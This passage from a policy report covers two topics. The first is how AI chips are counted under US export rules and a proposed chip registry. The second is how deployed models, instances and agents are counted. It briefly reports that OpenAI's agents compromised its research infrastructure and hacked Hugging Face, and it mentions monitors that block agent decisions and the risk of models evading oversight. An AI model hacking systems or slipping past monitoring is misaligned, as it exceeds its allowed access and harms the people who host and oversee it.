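Researchers more often use H100 equivalents, a chip's performance divided by that of an H100. The next table uses the law firm's approximate TPP figures. Its last column shows how many units it takes to exceed 12 million TPP, the threshold in the US rule of November 2026.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | H100 equivalents | Units to exceed 12 million TPP |
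|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 164 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 246 | 4 |

For a mixed group, the owner multiplies each chip type's TPP by the number of chips of that type and adds the results. For 400 H100s, 100 B200s and 50 B300s, this gives 6.3 million + 3.6 million + 2.7 million, or about 12.6 million TPP. Those 550 chips have the same total TPP as 798 H100s.

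The conversion captures only arithmetic speed. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has more and faster memory, which matters a great deal for inference because a chip has to keep reading the model's weights from memory as it produces text. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, defines H100 equivalents by processing performance alone. It argues this measure is most directly relevant to training but also a strong proxy for inference. That may hold for the world's stock as a whole, but the measure is a poor basis for comparing an operator that has H100s with one that has H200s, since the second can probably serve more users with the same TPP.

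The total also omits how the chips are connected. A thousand chips can efficiently train one large model together if they have fast connections, but not if they are spread across fifty separate offices. An inspector also can't tell from a figure in H100 equivalents how many chips to look for, because 1,000 H100 equivalents might be 1,000 H100s or 293 B300s. A useful report would therefore list the number of chips of each type, since anyone can calculate TPP or H100 equivalents from that list but can't recover the list from a converted total.

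### Who holds the world's chips

The best public estimates of chip stocks come from Epoch AI. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's stock exceeded 15 million H100 equivalents, based on data published on 8 January 2026. The data covered Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips, which together needed over 10 gigawatts of power. That figure is now almost a year old. *Compute Forecast* projected growth of 2.25 times a year from March 2025, and at that rate the stock would have passed 30 million by December 2026.

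Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, using company earnings, analysts' research and media reports, and then assigns the chips to owners. For Nvidia's largest customers, Epoch AI (2026) combines Nvidia's disclosures with analysts' figures and the customers' capital spending. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies. It assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group, because it has found no evidence of large sales outside China.

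On these estimates, the four largest owners at the end of 2025 were Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Epoch AI found that Google held the most, mainly because of the TPUs (tensor processing units) it designs itself. Reporting rules that depend on sales could miss much of Google's stock, because a company that installs its own chips in its own buildings doesn't sell them.

The error in the world total comes mostly from the sales estimates, while the owners' shares also depend on how Epoch AI divides those sales. The division is fairly reliable for chips that only one company uses, and less reliable for Nvidia's chips, which go to many buyers. Epoch AI states that it assigns ownership informally, without strict legal or financial criteria, and that it relies heavily on the public portion of analysts' research. If the world total were off by up to 20%, the true stock in January 2026 would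 have been between 12 and 18 million H100 equivalents. An error of 3 million would be about 4,000 times the threshold in the November rule. The estimates are good enough to show which companies are largest and how fast the total is growing, but not to detect a diverted shipment.

They also show who owns the chips rather than who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train and run their models on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) presents a separate data set that estimates how much compute five leading developers use.

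### The US rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately but which the agency may still revise after receiving comments. Chinese companies had been unable to buy the most advanced US chips, but they appeared free to rent them in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries. BIS wrote the rule to prevent such rentals.

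The main provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or any of about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the new definition of aggregate TPP as the sum of the TPP of all covered chips in a group.

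Only the computing power that restricted companies can use counts toward the threshold. An operator with 50,000 H100s needs no licence under this provision unless it rents more than 757 of them to such companies. The operator therefore needs to know how many chips it has and how many each customer uses. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's summary, advises operators to keep a running total for each group of related customers.

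Some of the law firms' summaries apply the threshold to compute provided to restricted "companies", others to compute provided to "a" restricted company. The difference could matter if two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H100s from one data centre, because each would have about 7.9 million TPP but together they would have 15.8 million. A cautious operator would use the combined figure.

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just short of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training the 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP model in the previous section would take them five years. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent frontier training within one data centre, but it still allows smaller models and a good deal of inference.

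**Linked data centres.** An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among linked sites. If it gives one restricted company 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, but the rule counts the combined 14.2 million. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), sites are linked if physical or digital networks connect them so that they operate as a single pool. Katten's summary mentions sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data. A restricted company might still rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, for a total of 3,500. Unless BIS treated those sites as linked, no operator would cross the threshold, and each would probably be unaware of the other four.

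The rule requires chip suppliers to find out who their customers' customers are. A supplier must obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks and be able to hand them to BIS. These records must show whether people or companies in Macau or the embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Without this presumption, suppliers would benefit from not asking, because the licence requirement depends on what they know.

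The checks also have to cover more than the company that signs the contract, because the rule applies to a customer in an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A data centre may find this hard to establish, since its records show who rents the chips but not always who receives the resulting model. Nvidia had already resisted a similar duty. Its top lawyer told officials in January 2026 that having to identify cloud customers before shipping would be a deal-killer for the company's sales to China, according to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker.

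BIS also regulates what happens after delivery. If a data centre abroad starts to provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies with chips it already has, the rule treats this as a transfer that needs BIS's authorisation, even though no chip has moved. Suppliers that ship without a licence must notify the recipient of this duty and keep a record of the notice. Data centres that were already above the threshold when the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

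The rule exempts computing used only by commercial recommender systems, which rank products or content for users. A supplier that relies on this exemption must report the restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks performed. Few other parts of the rule require suppliers to directly report the TPP that a particular customer receives. Katten notes, however, that the rule's preamble appears to contradict the exemption, because it would allow such services to continue for only 90 days without a licence.

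BIS also restated its interpretation of a 2023 control. Under that interpretation, the control already requires a licence if a restricted company is the exclusive or primary user of a data centre, meaning it uses more than 50% of the total compute. Because the test is based on share, it can apply to very small sites. A data centre that has 100 H100s and rents 60 to a Chinese company provides less than a tenth of 12 million TPP, but the 2023 control still covers it. Neither provision covers chips in data centres inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported.

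**Monthly reports.** A separate part of the rule requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. An exporter doesn't need the licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but must then file a report by the first business day of the following month. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the report's contents, which don't include serial numbers: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, the export classification, the product name and stock code, the TPP, the quantity and the date.

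These reports cover the receipts in the stock account but not the transfers or retirements. Suppose the operator with 10,000 H100s was a US company in Malaysia, and BIS had a monthly report for every chip the company had ever received. After the exchange of 400 chips, BIS's running total would be 10,400, while the building held 10,000. BIS couldn't tell from the reports that any chips had left, let alone which ones. The reports also omit shipments to most other countries, so BIS can't use them to calculate a worldwide total.

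### A cap on shipments and a plan for imports

Another US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), counts chips for a different purpose. It took effect on 15 January and allowed case-by-case licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule limits bandwidth separately because TPP does not measure it, and bandwidth is what distinguishes the H200 from the H100.

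The exporter must also certify that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers have received 300,000 units, for example, the limit is 150,000. Because BIS sets a separate limit for each product, it can count units without converting them to a common measure of computing power. But the rule sets no fixed ceiling on China's total computing power, which can grow as more products are added and American sales rise. An exporter that isn't the chip's maker would presumably need the maker's figures to know how close the product is to its limit.

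An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and it may test a representative sample from each batch. Testing confirms what each chip can do, but not how many chips the exporter has shipped. BIS relies on the exporter's certification for the quantity, though it plans to check such statements routinely by whatever method it considers appropriate. The limit may matter little now, since Nvidia has said it stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

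Malaysia plans to legally require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, who announced the requirement, said that 55 of 117 approved data centre projects had begun operating, and that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Import figures alone would not reveal this, because a company that imported 10,000 GPUs and re-exported 4,000 would still report 10,000 imports.

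Electricity use offers a partial check, because chips that have left the country no longer consume power there. If a site uses far too little power for its declared imports, officials have reason to ask questions. Estimating the number of chips from power use is unreliable. If each chip, with its cooling and other equipment, drew one to two kilowatts depending on the model and workload (an invented range), a site using 50 megawatts could have 25,000 to 50,000 chips. Tom's Hardware, whose analysis The Vanguard USA cites, called it "virtually impossible" to determine the number from power consumption alone. It also noted that the minister had not said whether operators would have to disclose models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites.

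### How a chip registry would work

None of these measures creates a list of individual chips. A chip registry would list each chip and follow it from the factory to the scrapyard. The Future of Life Institute's proposed register of GPUs in large clusters would have covered part of that path. A full registry would need rules for four kinds of event.

The entry begins at manufacture, after the chip has passed its final tests. The maker records a serial number, the model, the TPP and the date. Since server builders usually install chips in groups, such as eight in a server or 72 in a rack, the registry also has to record which chips are in which machine. Otherwise a technician could replace several chips in a server without changing the server's serial number, and the registry would be wrong even though no one had filed a false statement. Starting at manufacture also means the registry includes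 chips that designers keep for their own use, such as Google's TPUs.

When the chip changes hands, the seller files a **transfer** and remains responsible until the buyer confirms it, which gives the seller a reason to deal with identifiable buyers. This would expose the mismatch between 400 chips sent and 250 received as soon as the second company failed to confirm the rest. The registry might also need to record the main user, because the November rule applies to a change in who uses the chips, and a registry that lists only owners would not show it.

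**Location** is the data centre where the chip is installed. The owner declares it and updates it whenever the chip moves. The declaration alone doesn't prove where the chip is, but officials can test it by inspection or with signals from the chip. A later section covers both methods.

**Retirement** is the easiest stage to abuse, because a chip that the owner reports as scrapped leaves the active list, and nobody expects to see it again. Suppose that 3% of an operator's 10,000 H100s really fail each year. If the operator claims 6%, it can sell 300 working chips a year, about 4.7 million TPP, without leaving a gap in its records. A registry could reduce this risk by asking owners to prove that they destroyed the chip or to return it to its maker. It should also keep the serial numbers of retired chips, so that officials notice if one reappears.

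With these entries, the regulator could calculate every line of the stock account for every owner, so companies would no longer need to file totals. The registry would cover many millions of chips, but that is small compared with the vehicle registers of large countries. It would be harder to get other countries' chip makers to take part and to keep the list secure. Competitors and thieves would want a complete registry because it would show each company's capacity and where its most valuable equipment is.

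### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to address the problem of locating exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. At that stage, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would make the Commerce Department require a way of verifying the location of advanced AI chips. Chip makers would have to report credible information that chips had been diverted to restricted users, and the department would study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

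The bill left open how to verify a chip's location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three options: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, and signals that a chip sends when it comes online. An attestation is another declaration, while a signal comes from the hardware and is harder to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September that signals were the least expensive of the three, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

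The bill is now close to becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the act already contained it. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to include it in the final package, and her sources said the text had changed little. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

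Eastland describes the required mechanism as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final law keeps both options, its effect will depend largely on what the Commerce Department accepts as inventory monitoring. A list of serial numbers with regular checks would be close to a registry of exported chips, but a quarterly total would not detect the exchange of 400 chips. The mechanism would not switch off a diverted chip in either case. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, wants a bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect.

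The chip industry opposed the tracking requirement as impractical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to former congressional staff members who spoke to Semafor, Nvidia argued in 2025 that tracking would need entirely new technology and would be easy to fool, and its lobbyists warned that it could make the chips vulnerable to hackers. Trade groups quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* also expect mandatory tracking to discourage foreign customers, who might buy from Chinese competitors instead.

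Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's technical view. He told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had privately responded to the proposal with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, so the only evidence for the conversation is the recollection of a politician who supports the bill.

Nvidia's own products are better evidence. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported on 30 November 2026 that the company would require some overseas cloud providers to use it, so that they could show the Commerce Department which chips they had and where. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, and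 said the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if all of these were B300s, they would equal about 340,000 H100s, around 2% of the world's stock in January 2026.

This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for customers who cooperate, but it is less certain to work against those who don't. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software runs on the customer's servers and sends data to a service run by Nvidia, which has not explained how it will verify locations in an audit. The industry may therefore still be right about deception.

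### Chips sold before a registry

A registry that starts on a given date has no record of the chips already in use, so the stock account's opening figure is unknown and every later closing figure contains the same error. The gap would be very large, since at least 15 million H100 equivalents existed in January 2026. A set of 758 H100s, about 0.005% of that number, exceeds the November rule's threshold.

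Growth in the world's stock of chips would reduce the unregistered share fairly quickly. If the stock's total computing power grew 2.25-fold each year, every new chip was registered and nobody retired an old one, unregistered chips would make up 44% of computing power after one year, 20% after two and 9% after three. The number of unregistered chips would not fall, however, so a group that needed only a few thousand could still buy them second-hand. The oldest chips would be the hardest to trace because they would have had the most time to change owners.

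A government could start with chip makers' sales records, which can link serial numbers to first buyers. It could require current owners to register their chips by a deadline, then compare the registrations with the sales records. Suppose a maker had sold one million chips, owners registered 930,000, and 20,000 were proven scrapped. The remaining 50,000 would include lost chips, broken ones that nobody documented, stock forgotten in warehouses, and smuggled chips. If the registrations were genuine, smugglers could have at most 50,000 of that maker's chips. If an inspector later found one of the missing chips, its first buyer would have to explain whom it had sold the chip to.

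Software can also add some older chips to a tracking system. Fleet Intelligence works on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. TecnoAndroid reports that only the newer two support cryptographic attestation, in which the hardware proves its identity with a secret key. An H100's owner could install the software and report a serial number, but officials could be less sure that the number belonged to that chip. Owners of smuggled chips would have no reason to install the software unless they needed repairs, updates or other services that the maker could refuse to unregistered chips.

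## Counting deployed models, instances and agents

A complete chip registry would show officials where every chip is and who owns it, but not how many AI systems are running on the chips. That number depends on how large the models are, how fast each system has to work, and what the person counting treats as one system. AI companies have begun to publish such counts, mostly for agents that do research inside the company, but they use different units.

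### Seven possible units

| Unit | Who can measure it | What it is good for | How it miscounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | The developer; outsiders from announcements | Deciding which models to test | Counts each version separately; one model may run once or a million times |
| Products | The deployer; outsiders from public documents | Finding the company behind a service | Several products can share a model, and one product can use several |
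| Open sessions | The deployer | Seeing how many tasks are in progress | Includes idle sessions; each sub-agent may open its own |
| Simultaneous instances | Whoever runs the model's servers | Judging how many AIs can act at once | Counts an agent and its sub-agents separately; peaks at different hours don't add up |
| Agent-hours | The deployer, or the developer for internal use | Comparing agents with human labour | Adds parallel sub-agents, and sometimes waiting time |
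| Tokens produced | Whoever runs the model's servers | Measuring the volume of output | A token from a small model counts the same as one from a large model |
| Inference compute | The developer and data centre operator together | Dividing computing between training and use | Owner and tenant may both report it; better software gets more from the same amount |

In this table and below, a simultaneous instance is a session in which the model is producing text at that moment. Adding the peaks reported by different services can overstate the combined peak, because services are busy at different times. If one service peaks at 100,000 instances during the European working day and another at 100,000 during the American evening, a regulator who adds the two reports gets 200,000, even though that many instances never ran at once.

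Sub-agents make counting harder. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare five suppliers. The agent plans for 10 minutes, starts five sub-agents that work in parallel for 40 minutes, and then spends 10 minutes writing up their results. The user would report one agent working for an hour. A count of simultaneous instances would show five during the middle 40 minutes, or six if it included the waiting agent. The job took 3.7 agent-hours without the waiting time and 4.3 with it. Tokens are safer to add up because each comes from a single instance, but a company that counts tokens read as well as tokens produced will count the sub-agents' results twice, since the main agent has to read them. Company reports would be much clearer if they listed the agents that people started separately from the sub-agents.

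Double counting also happens between companies. If an agent uses models from two developers, and each developer reports the agents it serves, both count the same agent. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) surveyed practitioners with agent systems in use or in pilots and found that 59% of the systems used more than one model. Some teams keep an old model running beside its replacement because the upgrade would break their agent.

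Officials also need a good count to turn incidents into rates. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 602 reports of events involving AI agents and merged duplicates to get 487 records. In 336 of these a generative AI system had acted, and 81 of the 336 (24%) involved real harm. The paper warns against using the registry to estimate failure rates, because the records include many demonstrations by security researchers and nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. Ideally, the denominator would be agent-hours or actions, since a count of products would give a rarely used agent the same weight as a very busy one.

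### How many instances a set of chips can run

An outsider who knows the chips and the model can estimate the maximum number of instances:

simultaneous instances = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per instance

In a hypothetical example, an operator has 10,000 chips, and each produces 1,000 tokens per second across all its conversations, for a total of 10 million tokens per second. If each instance produces 50 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read, the chips support 200,000 instances at once. A typical session is idle much of the time, while the user reads or the agent waits for a program to finish. If sessions are active a quarter of the time, the same chips support 800,000 open sessions.

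If the operator switches to a model with four times as many active parameters, the same hardware produces about a quarter as many tokens, because producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter.

| Active parameters | Tokens per second per chip | Simultaneous instances | Open sessions | Inference compute per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 4,000 | 800,000 | 3.2 million | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
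| 100 billion | 1,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 400 billion | 250 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP |

The number of instances varies by a factor of 16, even though the operator has the same chips in each case. The chips also do the same amount of arithmetic, so inference compute stays at about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, more than the hypothetical 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP training run in the section on training compute.

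The operator can also change the count without changing the model. At 25 tokens per second per instance, the 100-billion-parameter model would support 400,000 instances, each working half as fast. The operator could therefore easily meet a legal limit on the number of instances by running fewer instances at higher speed or using a larger model, without necessarily reducing the amount of work done.

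Real hardware follows the formula only roughly. Output depends on memory speed as well as arithmetic speed, and long conversations take up memory that could have served other users. An operator may also have to split a large model over several chips, which then spend time exchanging data. Osogami objects to inference compute as a legal measure on the related ground that developers design some models specifically to reason with little compute. An instance of such a model may need far fewer operations than another to do the same work.

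The formula gives a maximum, and the actual number is often lower because chips have spare capacity, but the gap may be shrinking. In May 2026 Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated trends in the world's inference capacity and found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If so, operators have good reason to keep their chips busy.

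### What companies have published

The best-known count comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2026 it stated that about 30,000 agents had been doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* specifies that this figure covers Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so it excludes customers' agents and any on the company's other platforms. Within a day of Anthropic's statement, Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported over 30,000 agents "at the company", presenting the platform's count as one for the whole firm.

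Anthropic also disclosed that its monitoring software checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. If 30,000 agents ran around the clock, they accumulated about 22 million agent-hours that month. Each agent then made about 45 decisions an hour, assuming both figures cover the same agents. The blocking rate is more informative than the number of agents because it has a stated denominator and Anthropic can compare it from month to month. The rate measures how often the monitor intervened, not how often agents did something harmful.

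At the illustrative rate of 20 instances per chip, 30,000 agents would need 1,500 chips if they were all producing text at once, or 6,000 with the largest model in the table. Agents that spend half their time waiting for tests to finish would need fewer. These estimates rest on invented speeds, but they suggest that a developer with several hundred thousand chips could run many times more agents if it had useful work for them.

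OpenAI measures agent use in agent-hours. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. The ratio had been below one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday and reports that the figure includes sub-agents. OpenAI's text mentions including sub-agents only for a separate measure, the number of researchers who run four or more agents at once.

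The ratio of 3.1 could mean that each researcher had about three agents running during office hours, or about one running day and night. Without the organisation's headcount, outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of agents to compare with Anthropic's 30,000. The ratio also measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

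The same page gives usage in dollars, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Measuring usage in dollars makes it possible to add up work done by models of different sizes, since larger models usually cost more per token. But if OpenAI halved its prices, the reported figures would halve even if researchers used the agents just as much.

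Consumer companies more often publish numbers of users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, a figure that newspapers sometimes treat as a measure of how much AI is running. To estimate how many people are using a service at once, one also needs to know how long they use it:

people using it at once = weekly users × hours per user per week ÷ 168

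If each ChatGPT user spent half an hour a week on the service (an invented figure), about 2.4 million people would be using it at any moment, on average. Fewer instances would be producing text, because users spend much of that time reading and typing. Agents for professional work have fewer users but run much longer. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, average 20 hours a week with it. A million such users would mean about 119,000 people using it at once, compared with 3,000 for a million ChatGPT users at half an hour a week. Some programmers also run several sessions at once, which a count of users doesn't show.

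### What outsiders can count

Researchers without access to company data mostly count products. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept those that could carry out general tasks with limited supervision and had many users or a large company behind them. Another list they mention has more than 600 entries, so even the number of products depends heavily on the criteria. The index excludes products that companies use only internally, such as the platform on which Anthropic's 30,000 agents ran.

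Entries in the index can represent very different amounts of activity. Thirteen of the 30 are business platforms on which customers typically build their own agents, so a single entry may represent thousands of agents. Activity also varied widely among the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey, where about 43% served hundreds of users and 26% served between tens of thousands and more than a million a day.

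The index is more useful as a record of what companies disclose. For each of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information, such as the underlying model, the tools the agent can use and whether a user can stop it. They found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 fields, including 135 of the 240 about safety. Companies had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model behind it, for only four agents. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30. An empty field means that the researchers found no public information, so a company may have run tests and kept the results private.

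Websites can't easily fill the gap by counting the agents that visit them, because most of the agents in the index don't identify themselves as AI by default. But nearly all of the 30 agents depend on three families of models, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A government could therefore cover most of the leading public agents by getting token counts for those three families from the developers and the cloud companies that host their models, without questioning every company that builds an agent.

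### Why forecasts disagree

Forecasts of the number of agents differ far more than forecasts of the number of chips. *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* (Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues, 2025) forecasts 50 to 100 billion agents in 2026 and two to five trillion by 2036. Its main curve gives about 120 billion for 2028, over 90 times the 1.3 billion that the market research firm IDC predicted for that year in a 2025 forecast sponsored by Microsoft.

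Most of the difference probably comes from the definition. Refai-Ahmed and colleagues include chatbots, AI software embedded in devices and "microservices", the small programs that make up a larger online service. They also don't start from a count of agents. They assume 25 billion internet-connected devices in 2026, growing by 5% a year, and multiply them by an assumed number of agents per device, which rises from 2 to 100 over the decade:

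agents (in billions) = 25 × 1.05^t × 2 × 50^(t/10)

Here t is the number of years after 2026. For 2036 the formula gives about 4.1 trillion agents. This growth comes almost entirely from the assumption that the number of agents per device rises 50-fold in ten years, since the number of devices grows only 1.6-fold. The paper's second curve, which levels off toward an assumed ceiling of five trillion, gives about 1.8 trillion for 2036 if it also starts from 50 billion. The third curve, as printed, starts from practically no agents in 2026, so its formula probably contains an error.

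The capacity calculation provides a rough check on the forecast of fifty billion agents. If the world had 30 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, as the projection in the previous section implies, and all of them ran the illustrative 100-billion-parameter model, they would support about 600 million simultaneous instances. The forecast is more than 80 times that. It could still be right on its own definition, since most of its agents might be idle or run small programs on ordinary processors. But it can't be a forecast of AI systems like Claude or GPT working at the same time, and a policymaker who read it that way would badly overestimate how many there are.

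### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, both before and after release. A developer usually has a working model for some time before releasing it, and its staff and software may use the model heavily in that period. Public counts of products and users don't include internal use. This use matters partly because the newest model may be more capable than anything on the market, and partly because developers use their models to build the next ones. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

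Existing rules require developers to report on the risks of internal use but not its scale. Under California's SB 53, developers above the law's compute and revenue thresholds must explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. The state keeps these summaries confidential. A developer could comply without stating how many instances it runs or how much computing they use.

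Providers of general-purpose AI can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to describe how a model has been used and how they expect it to be used. The code explicitly includes use to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but it doesn't require a count of instances. The description goes into a report that is generally due by the time the model goes on the market, so officials may receive it only after months of internal use.

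The public therefore learns about the scale of internal use mainly from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the available evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". It recommends collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the research organisation GovAI, proposes metrics including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which an AI system subverts human control. OpenAI argues that the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself.

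Anthropic's disclosures show what such a report might contain. The company rates its research work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and found that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At that level, the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic also reported that in one week in July, safety work used about 6% of its research computing and about 12% of the computing for research carried out by AI. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that computing that served safety and capability equally was counted as capability work, so the true safety shares may be somewhat higher. A single week is weak evidence about a whole year, and a regulator would want to choose which week is measured.

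The share of computing that a developer uses internally depends on which uses are counted and whether the total is all computing or only inference. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 50,000 for training, 40,000 to serve customers and 10,000 to run models for its own staff. Staff use is then 10% of all its computing and 20% of its inference. But if half of the training chips are generating attempts for reinforcement learning, 35,000 chips are running models inside the company, and a report limited to models that help staff would omit 25,000 of them.

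That omission could matter for safety, since models can cause damage while they are still in training or testing. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Its models had also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A count of internal instances should therefore cover every model with access to tools, whatever its purpose.

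The aftermath also showed why reports should cover all of a developer's models. On 7 August OpenAI tightened security for Astra, then its most capable model. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the decline, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. A regulator who received figures for Astra-class models alone would have thought that OpenAI had cut reinforcement learning by more than half.

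Outside reviewers can check some of this, though readers then have to trust the reviewers. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview staff. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" from the published report, which made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others speed up too. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid much of that problem.

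### Models that anyone can download

All the counts so far depend on a company that runs the model or controls access to it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the developer doesn't see how many copies are running or what they do. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, so the uncounted systems may be nearly as capable as the counted ones.

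The number of downloads is a poor substitute for counting instances. A company might download a model once and install it on the 10,000 chips in the example, creating 200,000 instances. Another company's automated test might download the same file a thousand times a day and delete it each time. People also pass on copies and publish modified versions under new names, which the original developer may never hear about.

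Some use of open models remains visible to others. A company that runs these models for paying customers can count the tokens those customers use, and a data centre operator knows how many chips each tenant holds. Nobody can easily count the models that people run on their own machines, and small models can run on laptops that a registry of advanced chips would not cover.

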